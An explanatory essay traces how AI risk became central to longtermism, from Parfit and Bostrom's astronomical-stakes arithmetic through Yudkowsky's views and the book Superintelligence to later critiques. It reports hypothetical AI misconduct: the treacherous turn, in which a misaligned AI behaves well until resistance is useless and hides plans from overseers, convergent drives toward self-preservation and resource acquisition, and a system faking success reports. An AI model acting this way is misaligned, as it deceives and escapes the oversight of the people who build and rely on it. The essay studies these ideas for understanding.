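# How AI Risk Came to Dominate Longtermist Priorities

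## What is longtermism, and in what sense does AI dominate it?

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Many of its adherents came to it through academic philosophy, especially at Oxford, or through effective altruism, a movement that began around 2010 and tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Longtermists could work on anything with lasting effects, such as nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change or the design of political institutions, but artificial intelligence has become their main concern.

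William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, proposed the name "longtermism" in October 2017 for an idea that already existed. Until then, people had spoken of an interest in reducing existential risk. That phrase was clumsy, and it was misleading because someone can want to prevent human extinction purely for the sake of people alive today, or can care about the far future while working mainly on the values that later generations will inherit.

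Longtermism differs from ordinary prudence in its time scale. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, contrast the familiar call to plan for decades or perhaps a century with the longtermist view that effects thousands or even millions of years away may determine what we should do now. This view is hard to reconcile with the common practice in economics of counting wellbeing for less merely because it comes later. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, one life today counts as much as about three million lives a thousand years from now. MacAskill wants a definition of longtermism that rules out such discounting.

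Strong longtermism is the stronger claim that influence on the long-term future is the most important consideration in our main decisions. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill defend it in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, and Thornley's *Summary* of that paper separates a claim about value from a claim about duty. The claim about value is that far-future effects matter most to how good our actions are. Greaves and MacAskill reach the claim about duty by adding the premise that if some option has much better effects than the rest, requires comparatively little sacrifice and breaks no serious moral constraint, we should take it. A person can accept longtermism and reject all of this. For example, someone who thinks a country should spend much more on its distant descendants, but still less than it spends on its hospitals, is an ordinary longtermist.

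### The vocabulary of risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2002. Because it includes lost potential, a world dictatorship that never ended would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody, whereas a ten-year dictatorship would be horrible but humanity could recover from it. A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers.

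Longtermists' interest in AI comes mostly from the idea of superintelligence. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined this as an intellect that far outstrips the most gifted humans in nearly every domain, including scientific work, social skills and general wisdom. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects. He left open what a superintelligence would be made of and whether it would be conscious. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

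An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. This can happen without malice. For example, engineers who reward a system for reporting success may end up with one that fakes its reports. In a weak system, this is a nuisance that the engineers can fix. Longtermists worry that a misaligned superintelligence could stop anyone from fixing it, making an ordinary engineering mistake permanent.

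### Why the last one per cent matters so much

Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, which is worth 100 lives in expectation and so has a higher expected value than saving one life for certain. Few people who reason this way calculate expected value every time. 80,000 Hours' *Expected value* treats expected value as an ideal for choosing between actions and warns that explicit estimates can go wildly wrong when the model behind them leaves something out.

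The best-known argument for caring about extinction in particular comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is clearly worse than the one before it, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed the difference between the 99% war and extinction is greater.

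Of 8 billion people, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and extinction kills the remaining 80 million too. If only deaths count, the step from peace to the 99% war is 99 times as large as the step from that war to extinction. But Parfit pointed out that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. Greaves and MacAskill suppose a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts that long, with ten billion lives in each century. That gives 100 trillion expected future lives (ten million centuries × ten billion lives × 0.001). If the survivors of the 99% war rebuild, only extinction forfeits those lives, so the step to extinction is more than 12,000 times as large as the step from peace to the war.

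On the total view, an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, so adding happy people is good and those 100 trillion people count. *Population Ethics*, an article in an online textbook on utilitarianism, calculates total wellbeing by multiplying the number of people by their average wellbeing, so 100 people at level 10 are exactly as good as 200 people at level 5. The total view implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members all flourish. On a person-affecting view, only the wellbeing of people who exist or will exist anyway matters, so failing to create happy people is no loss. The 100 trillion people would then not count, and the 99% war would again be most of the disaster, though extinction would still be terrible because eight billion people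 would die.

Parfit thought that some people who do not hold the total view would share his conclusion. They see little value in a mere sum of happiness but care about science, art and moral progress, whose greatest achievements may come in later centuries.

The claim that the survivors would rebuild is a less noticed weak point. Standard economic models of fertility differ on whether the population would recover. In some, a war that destroys half the people and half the capital leaves wages, and therefore family sizes, roughly unchanged, so the population stays permanently at half of what it would have been. If those models are right, preventing a very large disaster short of extinction can be as valuable per death averted as preventing extinction.

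Parfit's guess about public opinion was correct. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked a British sample a version of his question in which 80% of people die instead of 99%. Among the 213 people who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought the step to extinction was the larger one. The figure rose to 50% among people reminded of the long-term consequences, and to 77% among those who read that the surviving civilisation would be long-lived and wonderful. So a good part of the disagreement seems to come from what people have in mind when they answer and how good they expect the future to be.

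Persuading people to go from there to longtermist priorities is harder. The median American respondent to Coleman and colleagues put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to reach 30% before prevention should be society's top priority. In another of their surveys, respondents ranked extinction sixth of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. A short training course in expected value did not change how people ranked it.

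Longtermists base their ranking of priorities on the claim that the possible future is so large that small changes in the chance of reaching it outweigh almost everything else. They call this claim "astronomical stakes". Writers often call it "astronomical waste" instead, according to the Effective Altruism Forum wiki's entry *Astronomical waste*, but Bostrom's 2003 term refers to the value lost through delay in settling the universe.

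### The organisations

A handful of institutions recur throughout this history.

- The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence is a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins; it took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or MIRI, in 2013, as *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, another wiki entry, records.
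- The Future of Humanity Institute was Bostrom's research centre at Oxford from 2005 until its closure in 2024.
- GiveWell looks for charities, mostly in global health, that save or improve the most lives per dollar.
- Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017); since November 2025 its name has been Coefficient Giving.
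- 80,000 Hours, whose name is the rough length of a working life, advises people on careers that do good.
- Forethought is a small research group, with MacAskill among its members, that studies how the world should prepare for very advanced AI.

### Three claims about dominance

People who say that AI dominates longtermism may mean that it dominates the arguments, that it dominates the funding and careers, or that it deserves to dominate. Any one of these claims can be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

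*Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney 2023) describes the standard case for longtermism as concentrating on a small set of risks to the far future. AI is prominent in that set, but the worked figures that Thornley reports from Greaves and MacAskill concern asteroids and pandemics. Greaves and MacAskill put the expected number of future lives at 10²⁴ or more, which allows for settlement of space and for digital minds (AI systems or emulated brains that might have experiences or interests that matter morally). Spending $1.2 billion to detect the remaining large asteroids would cut the chance of extinction within a century by about one in 300 billion. Multiplying that reduction by 10²⁴ lives and dividing by the cost gives roughly 300,000 lives saved per $100, in expectation. By the same calculation, a $250 billion pandemic programme that lowers the risk by one in 2.2 million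 would save about 200 million lives per $100. The best charities that work on near-term problems save about 0.025 lives for the same money.

The summary gives no such calculation for AI. It does mention a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe for $1 billion, but only to illustrate the objection that pursuing small probabilities of huge benefits is fanatical. The asteroid and pandemic calculations depend on counting people who would otherwise never exist. Greaves and MacAskill argue that guiding the development of superintelligence matters even to those who refuse to count them, because it can also reduce the chance of a future full of bad lives, which they say matters on every plausible moral view. The case for prioritizing AI therefore holds under most moral theories, but it relies on the empirical assumptions that superintelligence will shape the world for a very long time and that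 people today can predictably steer it.

Whether AI dominates in money and careers depends heavily on which total its share is measured against. Coefficient Giving (2025) put its giving since 2014 at more than $4 billion, but that total includes causes that are not longtermist. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists global health and animal rights alongside AI safety, and reports that outside donors gave more than $300 million on the funder's advice, mostly to global health. For 2026, the funder has set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations. AI could therefore receive nearly all the money given for longtermist reasons and still receive a much smaller share of all giving by effective altruists. Similarly, AI's share of careers will be larger among people who work on existential risk than among everyone in the effective altruism movement.

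Neither the popularity of the arguments nor the size of the grants shows whether AI deserves its place. Effective altruists compare problems by scale (how big they are), neglectedness (how little others work on them) and solvability (how easily more work would reduce them). AI could lead on scale and still be a poor use of the next dollar if nobody knew what to do about it. It could also deserve more funding than it gets.

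MIRI's history is a good reason to distinguish the importance of a problem from the usefulness of a particular response to it. By MIRI's account, its founders set it up in 2000 to speed progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky concluded that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem, and the institute turned to working on that. It now holds that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone has solved the problem. MIRI believed throughout that superintelligence matters enormously, but it reversed its position on what to do about it. A donor who accepted the importance of AI in 2000 and paid to speed it up would, in the institute's current view, have made things worse.

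### Timeline, 1996 to 2026

- 1996: Yudkowsky, aged 17, publishes "Staring into the Singularity", an online essay in favour of creating smarter-than-human minds quickly.
- 1998: Bostrom makes the case that superhuman AI will arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.
- 2000: The Singularity Institute comes into being on 27 July, the date in *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.
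- 2003: Bostrom publishes his paper on astronomical waste.
- 2012: Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, publishes a critique of the Singularity Institute on 11 May.
- 2014: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appears and becomes a best-seller, as The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) recounts.
- 2017: Open Philanthropy becomes independent in June, and MacAskill proposes the word "longtermism" in October.
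- 2025: Open Philanthropy renames itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November.
- 2026: Coefficient Giving, still the largest funder of AI safety, sets aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations.

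## How did Yudkowsky and Bostrom first tie superintelligence to astronomical stakes?

The idea of a self-improving machine is older than either man's work. The British statistician I. J. Good described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would probably happen in the twentieth century. He also thought human survival depended on building such a machine early.

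Good argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, and he raised danger only in the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted the passage in a talk at a NASA symposium. His *Technological Singularity* (1993) compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the rise of human life on Earth.

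### From speed to safety: Yudkowsky, 1996 to 2008

Yudkowsky began with the hopeful side of superintelligence. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalls reading a sentence in Vinge's *True Names* about a point in history beyond which extrapolation breaks down, and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, told a mailing list about the essay that resulted, "Staring into the Singularity". It offered readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, posted his definition of superintelligence to the same list.

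In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) defined failure as any event that sterilised the Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system. He thought the most likely cause was nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. To prevent this, he wanted programmers to build a "seed AI", less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself, by 2010 and preferably by 2005, before nanotechnological weapons could destroy humanity. The finished AI would then decide for itself what to do. Yudkowsky proposed a non-profit institute to pay for the work, and hoped that most of its money would eventually come from Silicon Valley millionaires. He also thought supporters should be prepared to evade the rules if governments regulated AI.

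So Yudkowsky was already worried about extinction in 1999, but he did not expect AI to cause it. *That Tiny Note of Discord* explains why. In 1997 he believed that any superintelligence would work out what was right, better than people could, and then do it. He also reasoned that if nothing is right or wrong, no action is a mistake, so building a superintelligence could not be one either.

In 2000 Yudkowsky noticed a gap in his reasoning: some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life has no meaning. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding the new Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky felt he owed Atkins a project he would not regret helping. He thought the flaw was minor and tried to fix it by working out how programmers could write a backup morality into an AI. He had never tried to specify a morality in technical detail, without relying on a mysterious "rightness"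 that the machine would discover for itself. By his own account, his reasons for starting hardly mattered. He changed his mind because he learned from the detailed work how hard the problem was.

By June 2001, Yudkowsky had written *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a work of nearly book length (Yudkowsky, 2001). He argued that the more powerful an AI is, the larger the consequences of success or failure, and that the future of humanity was at stake. Designers could not rely on restraining the AI by force or keeping it ignorant, he wrote, because it might improve far past the human level. In one case he discussed, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, and the AI converts the solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. He expected sceptics to raise such cases, and hoped that an AI with a full understanding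 of human judgement would avoid them.

Yudkowsky still wanted AI soon. He argued that AI should come before nanotechnology because safe AI would reduce the risk from nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would reduce the risk from AI. He also thought delay would not make AI safer. It would bring more computing power, which makes an AI easier to build but does not obviously make a friendly AI easier to build. With enough computing power, any good hacker might create an AI, or someone might create one by accident. He expected friendliness to add at most a tenth to the programming effort required for the rest of the AI.

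He warned that panic about existential risk leads to bad choices. People who find every such risk equally unacceptable may prefer a plan with a 5% chance of avoiding all danger and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk over a plan that is certain to carry a 20% risk. The first plan's overall risk of catastrophe is 85.5% (0.95 × 0.90).

The last step took longer, and LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates this final change of mind to 2003. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, describes realising that nature can kill a person who does everything he is supposed to do, and that a clever argument for pressing ahead would be no protection if the AI did not work as intended. He decided he had to stop and admit that he did not yet know how to build one.

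Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. Yudkowsky replied that friendliness is not a module that engineers can add to an AI or leave out, and that nobody can see what the problem requires while worrying about rivals and deadlines. Legg answered that Yudkowsky's group was still unlikely to affect the future, because it was small, was attempting a harder problem than its rivals, and had fewer methods to choose from. Yudkowsky's reply explains why he would not hurry, but it does not resolve Legg's worry, because a careful group that finishes second can prevent a disaster only if the winner uses its work.

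Yudkowsky presented his mature view to a more academic readership in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press in 2008. Yudkowsky (2006) opened the draft by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. He argued that an AI could kill people without hating them, because it might have another use for their atoms. He still thought AI could rescue humanity, though, and his title described AI as both a positive and a negative factor in global risk.

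Yudkowsky's forecasts have held up poorly. Neither a seed AI nor a nanotechnological war had arrived by the end of 2010. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents evidence that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career, but also acknowledges that he developed many of the first arguments about AI risk. Those arguments do not depend on his predicted dates, but his record is a reason not to take his probabilities on trust.

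### One risk on Bostrom's list

In his first paper on superintelligence, Bostrom wrote that he expected superhuman AI by about 2033. He compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of computer hardware and considered where the software might come from. He was still adding postscripts to the paper in 2008.

In 2002 Bostrom published the paper that defined existential risk and sorted the possible catastrophes into types. He called sudden disasters that end in extinction "Bangs". Yudkowsky noted that Bostrom listed eleven Bangs in order of probability and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth. Bostrom ranked it below the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone shuts down. At this point he treated AI as one serious risk among several.

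In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom called superintelligence the most important invention people would ever make, because it would do research itself and bring explosive progress in every science and technology. He thought it might even be better than people at ethics, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking well. The young Yudkowsky had found that thought reassuring, but Bostrom did not, because a superintelligence would get its original motives from its designers. If they gave it the overriding goal of making paperclips, it might turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

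### The calculation of 2003

In the same year, Bostrom's paper on astronomical waste estimated how much humanity loses by not having settled space yet. Stars are giving off energy that nobody is using to support worthwhile lives. His main estimate has four steps.

1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. With advanced nanotechnology, a civilisation could draw about 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star. All the stars together would supply 10¹³ × 10⁴² = 10⁵⁵ operations per second.
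3. A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and simulating its surroundings would add little. The supercluster could therefore run 10⁵⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ human minds at once.
4. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives.

A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss is around 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. He made a second estimate using only biological humans, for readers who doubt that computers could run minds. It assumes ten billion people around each star, which gives 10²³ people at a time and a loss of more than ten trillion lives for every second of delay.

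Bostrom rejected his initial conclusion from these figures, that a utilitarian should speed up technology above all else, because humanity might never settle space at all. Suppose a settled universe would produce value at a steady rate for *T* years. A delay of *d* years loses a fraction *d*/*T* of that value, and raising the chance of settlement by one percentage point gains 0.01 of it. The two are equal when *d* = 0.01 × *T*. Galaxies last for billions of years, and even if *T* is only one billion, reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to 10 million years. If survival is uncertain, the break-even delay is longer, because delay loses value only if humanity survives.

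The 10³⁸ lives cancel out of this comparison, so safety would outweigh speed by the same factor even if each star supported only one person. The number of lives matters when someone compares existential risk with a cause outside the calculation, such as poverty relief.

People today could delay the settlement of space by years or decades at most. A ten-year delay would lose one part in 100 million of a billion-year future, so reducing existential risk by one in 100 million would make up for it. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians could replace their usual maxim with "Minimize existential risk!"

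### Where superintelligence comes in

This arithmetic applies equally to anything that would kill everyone, including an asteroid. The link to AI comes from Bostrom's other papers and from Yudkowsky, who argued that a badly designed superintelligence could destroy the future and that a well-designed one could protect it. In 2001, Yudkowsky described how a friendly superintelligence might act as an operating system for the whole solar system, a "Sysop", which would let people live as they liked but stop anyone from attacking or tormenting others.

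Nearly all the lives in the larger estimate also depend on computers. Counting minds run on computers instead of biological humans multiplies the population by 10¹⁵. In Bostrom's calculation these are ordinary human minds, but running them would require technology far beyond ours, and superintelligence would be the quickest way to get it.

The hope that superintelligence will protect civilisation is a reason to build it quickly, while the fear that it will destroy civilisation is a reason to wait. If dangers other than AI have a 0.1% chance each year of ending civilisation, and a friendly superintelligence would remove them, then waiting ten years for it reduces the expected future by about 1%. That is a million times the loss from leaving starlight unused for those ten years. The wait is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI itself by more than about one percentage point. In 1999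 Yudkowsky saw hardly any risk from AI and a great deal from nanotechnology, so he wanted to race. He later wanted to stop, though the stakes were the same, because his view of the engineering had changed and he believed that a hurried AI would be deadly.

### Three moral premises

Bostrom's argument requires value to add up across people, so that one person's wellbeing counts just as much however many others are happy. One could object that the trillionth happy life adds less than the first, perhaps because it contains nothing new. Bostrom replied that his conclusion holds as long as a significant part of what is good adds up across people. This reply fails if value has a ceiling that one thriving solar system would almost reach. The other stars would then hardly matter and the stakes would no longer be astronomical, although going extinct before reaching the ceiling would still be far worse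 than reaching it late.

The argument also assumes no discounting of later wellbeing, though Bostrom said his conclusion could survive some. He was right about the size of the stakes, since even at 1.5% a year, 10³⁸ lives a thousand years from now count as much as more than 10³¹ lives today. The trade between safety and speed depends much more on this assumption. At 1.5%, an eight-month delay loses 1% of the value of everything that follows, so if survival is otherwise likely, reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about eight months, rather than Bostrom's 10 million years. The usual defence of his premise is that a person's date of birth has no more bearing on the value of their happiness than their place of birth. Anyone who rejects that defence has a much stronger reason to favour speed.

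Finally, the future lives have to be worth living, and a critic could object that a settled universe might contain suffering on the same enormous scale. Bostrom thought he was assuming little, because most people believe that typical lives today are worthwhile, and a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could surely provide at least tolerable conditions. But a civilisation that could provide them might not do so. Yudkowsky had already imagined a settlement with impregnable defences whose rulers create and torture trillions of victims, and this was one of his reasons for wanting a Sysop. If he was right to worry about such places, whether the future is worth saving depends partly on what kind of superintelligence people build.

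Bostrom conceded that the case changes on a person-affecting view, on which speed matters as well as safety. His claim that "even the slightest effect" on humanity's chances outweighs any delay is also open to the objection that it is a form of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff seems to determine what one should do.

### How far AI stood out in 2008

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both spoke at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked the participants for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The table gives the median answers.

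| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
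| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19%. AI and nanotechnology weapons tied for first place, one percentage point above war, so AI did not dominate even at a conference of people interested in catastrophes. The estimates were rough guesses by a self-selected group. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and warned that several biases could have affected the results.

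AI stood out because its median estimate was 5% both for a billion deaths and for extinction, which suggests that participants expected an AI disaster on that scale to leave no survivors. For nuclear war, the median for extinction was a tenth of the median for a billion deaths, and for an engineered pandemic it was a fifth. Anyone who agreed with Parfit that the last deaths matter most therefore had reason to worry about AI more than its place in a list of ordinary disasters would suggest.

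The participants did not agree on what to do about it. Several recommended nuclear disarmament, and the group showed much interest in defences against the misuse of biotechnology. Some wanted governments to avoid funding AI and other emerging technologies, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure the right people developed them first.

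## What did the book Superintelligence add in 2014, and has its argument held up?

Six years after the Oxford conference, Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Many of its ideas were old. The self-improving machine came from Good, the machine that kills people out of indifference came from Yudkowsky, and the paperclip factories came from Bostrom's own 2003 paper. Bostrom joined these ideas into one long argument and named its steps, so that critics could attack each one separately.

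1. Once an AI can do much of the work of improving itself, its intelligence grows explosively. Bostrom thought the rise from human level to superintelligence would very probably take somewhere between minutes and a few years.
2. The project that gets through this explosion first may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world.
3. Almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. This is the orthogonality thesis, and it means that nobody can count on a superintelligence to be kind because it is clever.
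4. Very different final goals lead to the same sub-goals. Whatever an agent wants, it will usually get more of it by surviving, keeping its present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence.
5. A misaligned AI that is still weak has a reason to behave well, because its makers would otherwise correct it. When resistance has become useless, it acts on its own goals. This is the treacherous turn.
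6. People therefore have to solve the control problem, how to limit what a superintelligence can do or shape what it wants, before the first one exists.

Bostrom modelled the first step with a formula. The rate at which intelligence grows equals optimisation power (the design effort going into it) divided by recalcitrance (the effort that each unit of improvement takes). In the version that Thorstad (2024) criticises in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. A simple equation reproduces those figures. It assumes that human designers alone would double the machine's intelligence every 18 months, and that the machine starts by contributing as much design effort as they do and contributes more as it improves. The equation is d*I*/d*t* = *k* × *I* × (1 + *I*), where *I* is the machine's intelligence, starting at 1, and *k*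 is ln 2 ÷ 18 per month. Inside the brackets, the 1 is the human effort and the *I* is the machine's.

The second step depends on the shape of this curve. A rival three months behind has about half the leader's intelligence after 15 months, but only a thirtieth of it after 17.9 months. If intelligence instead doubled every 18 months, a leader three months ahead would always be about 12% more intelligent than the rival, which is too small an advantage to take over the world.

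### Why good behaviour proves little

The treacherous turn makes the argument hard to test. In an extract from the book, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagines years in which driverless vehicles and military robots cause less harm as they become smarter. Engineers conclude that smarter AI is safer, which is true only of weak systems. They test a self-improving AI in an isolated environment, see it cooperate, and let it out.

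The AI need not have planned this from the start. Bostrom describes one whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers and earns money until it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happier, and it hides the idea if anyone could still stop it. Another AI might malfunction in some reassuring way and accept being shut down because it expects its makers to give its successor a similar goal.

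Good behaviour can never refute an argument of this kind. The argument could still be true, but the case for it has to rest on other evidence, above all evidence about how AI systems come to have goals.

### The cosmic endowment

Bostrom also raised his estimate of the stakes. He calculated that probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 2 × 10²⁰ stars before the expansion of the universe carried the rest out of range. He called the resources within reach humanity's "cosmic endowment". If one star in ten has a planet that people can make habitable, each planet supports a billion people for a billion years, and a life lasts a century, the total is 2 × 10²⁰ × 0.1 × 10⁹ × 10⁷, or 2 × 10³⁵ lives. Bostrom gave the figure as around 10³⁵, or at least 10⁵⁸ if the minds run on computers.

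The book's last sentence describes reducing existential risk and reaching a future that uses this endowment well as "our principal moral priority (at least from an impersonal and secular perspective)". Possible future people count from an impersonal perspective, as they do on the total view, but none of the six steps depends on counting them.

### Reception, 2014 and 2015

The book quickly reached people with money and influence. Elon Musk endorsed it in August 2014 and said AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates recommended it the following March. Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, wrote that year that he had read nothing better on the risks of AI. Reviewers were more guarded. The Economist's reviewer thought the book valuable but complained that much of it was speculation resting on conjecture.

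In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, hosted about 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and other experts in Puerto Rico. In the institute's review of the year, Conn (2015) reports that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the meeting, and that essentially everyone there had signed an open letter about AI safety by the end. Conn was writing for the organiser, so the contrast may be slightly overstated. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT and Daniel Dewey of Oxford drafted the letter, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, and it eventually collected more than five thousand signatures.

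Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants. According to Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he said he did so because leading AI researchers were saying safety mattered and he agreed with them. Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July the institute announced grants to 37 of them, totalling $7 million. Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky was moving away from his 2012 scepticism.

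The letter's signatures are weak evidence that AI researchers accepted Bostrom's argument. It called for AI systems that are robust, beneficial and do what people want, which even someone who thought an intelligence explosion was nonsense could support. But the letter and the grants made safety a respectable topic for AI researchers.

### Garfinkel on the missing links

Some of the most useful criticism came from inside effective altruism. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, argued for "measured skepticism" in a talk titled *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018). Garfinkel accepted that AI could matter as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, but asked whether that should change what anyone does today. This is a good question, because someone in 1750 who foresaw the industrial revolution would have had little idea how to improve it.

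He went further two years later in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Among other ideas, he criticised the "brain in a box" picture, in which the world has only narrow AI until one project suddenly produces a general mind. If abilities instead improve smoothly but unevenly across many systems, people will meet weak versions of each problem before the fatal version. For example, engineers will be able to study systems that deceive clumsily before one can deceive perfectly.

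Garfinkel also objected that the classic arguments draw conclusions about the minds engineers will build from claims about which minds are possible. The orthogonality thesis shows that a highly intelligent machine with terrible goals is possible, but not how likely engineers are to build one. Most ways of arranging the parts of an aircraft produce something that can't fly, but nobody picks an arrangement at random. In machine learning, the same training shapes what a system can do and what it tries to do, so engineers may not first build a powerful mind and then try to give it a goal.

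This seems right as a criticism of the book, but the conclusion remains a hypothesis about training. It depends on whether the process that makes systems capable also gives them the goals their makers intend, which we can't determine from orthogonality.

### Thorstad on the explosion

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes the first step. He grants that AI may reach human level but denies there is good reason to expect its intelligence to keep accelerating until it is several orders of magnitude beyond ours. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs much stronger evidence than Bostrom offers.

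His main reason is that ideas get harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in the chip industry fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, only by using much more labour and capital. AI researchers would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries are made first, whoever is looking for them.

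Bottlenecks could also slow an intelligence explosion. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which a clever program can't build quickly. Thorstad adds that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of 33 million, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear gains in performance.

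He also gives an example of how extrapolation can fail. A famous 1960 model of accelerating population growth implied that the world's population would be infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected about 11 billion people by 2100.

Thorstad argues persuasively against growth that continues towards infinity, but less persuasively against limited growth that would still be dangerous. By his own bottleneck arithmetic, automation could make research ten times faster, which would fit a decade of progress into a year. His chip example also supports the opposing view. Moore's law held for four decades despite falling research productivity because inputs rose to compensate, and AI that does research is a new way to raise inputs. Whether progress is "linear" also depends on the scale used to measure it. Every 400 points on the Elo scale in chess multiplies a player's odds against a given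 opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

### Ngo and Carlsmith: the argument without the explosion

By 2020, people worried about AI were restating the case to rely less on a sudden takeoff. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, called his version the "second species" argument. People control the Earth because of their intelligence, so if they build much more intelligent agents that don't want to obey them, humanity may become the second most powerful species.

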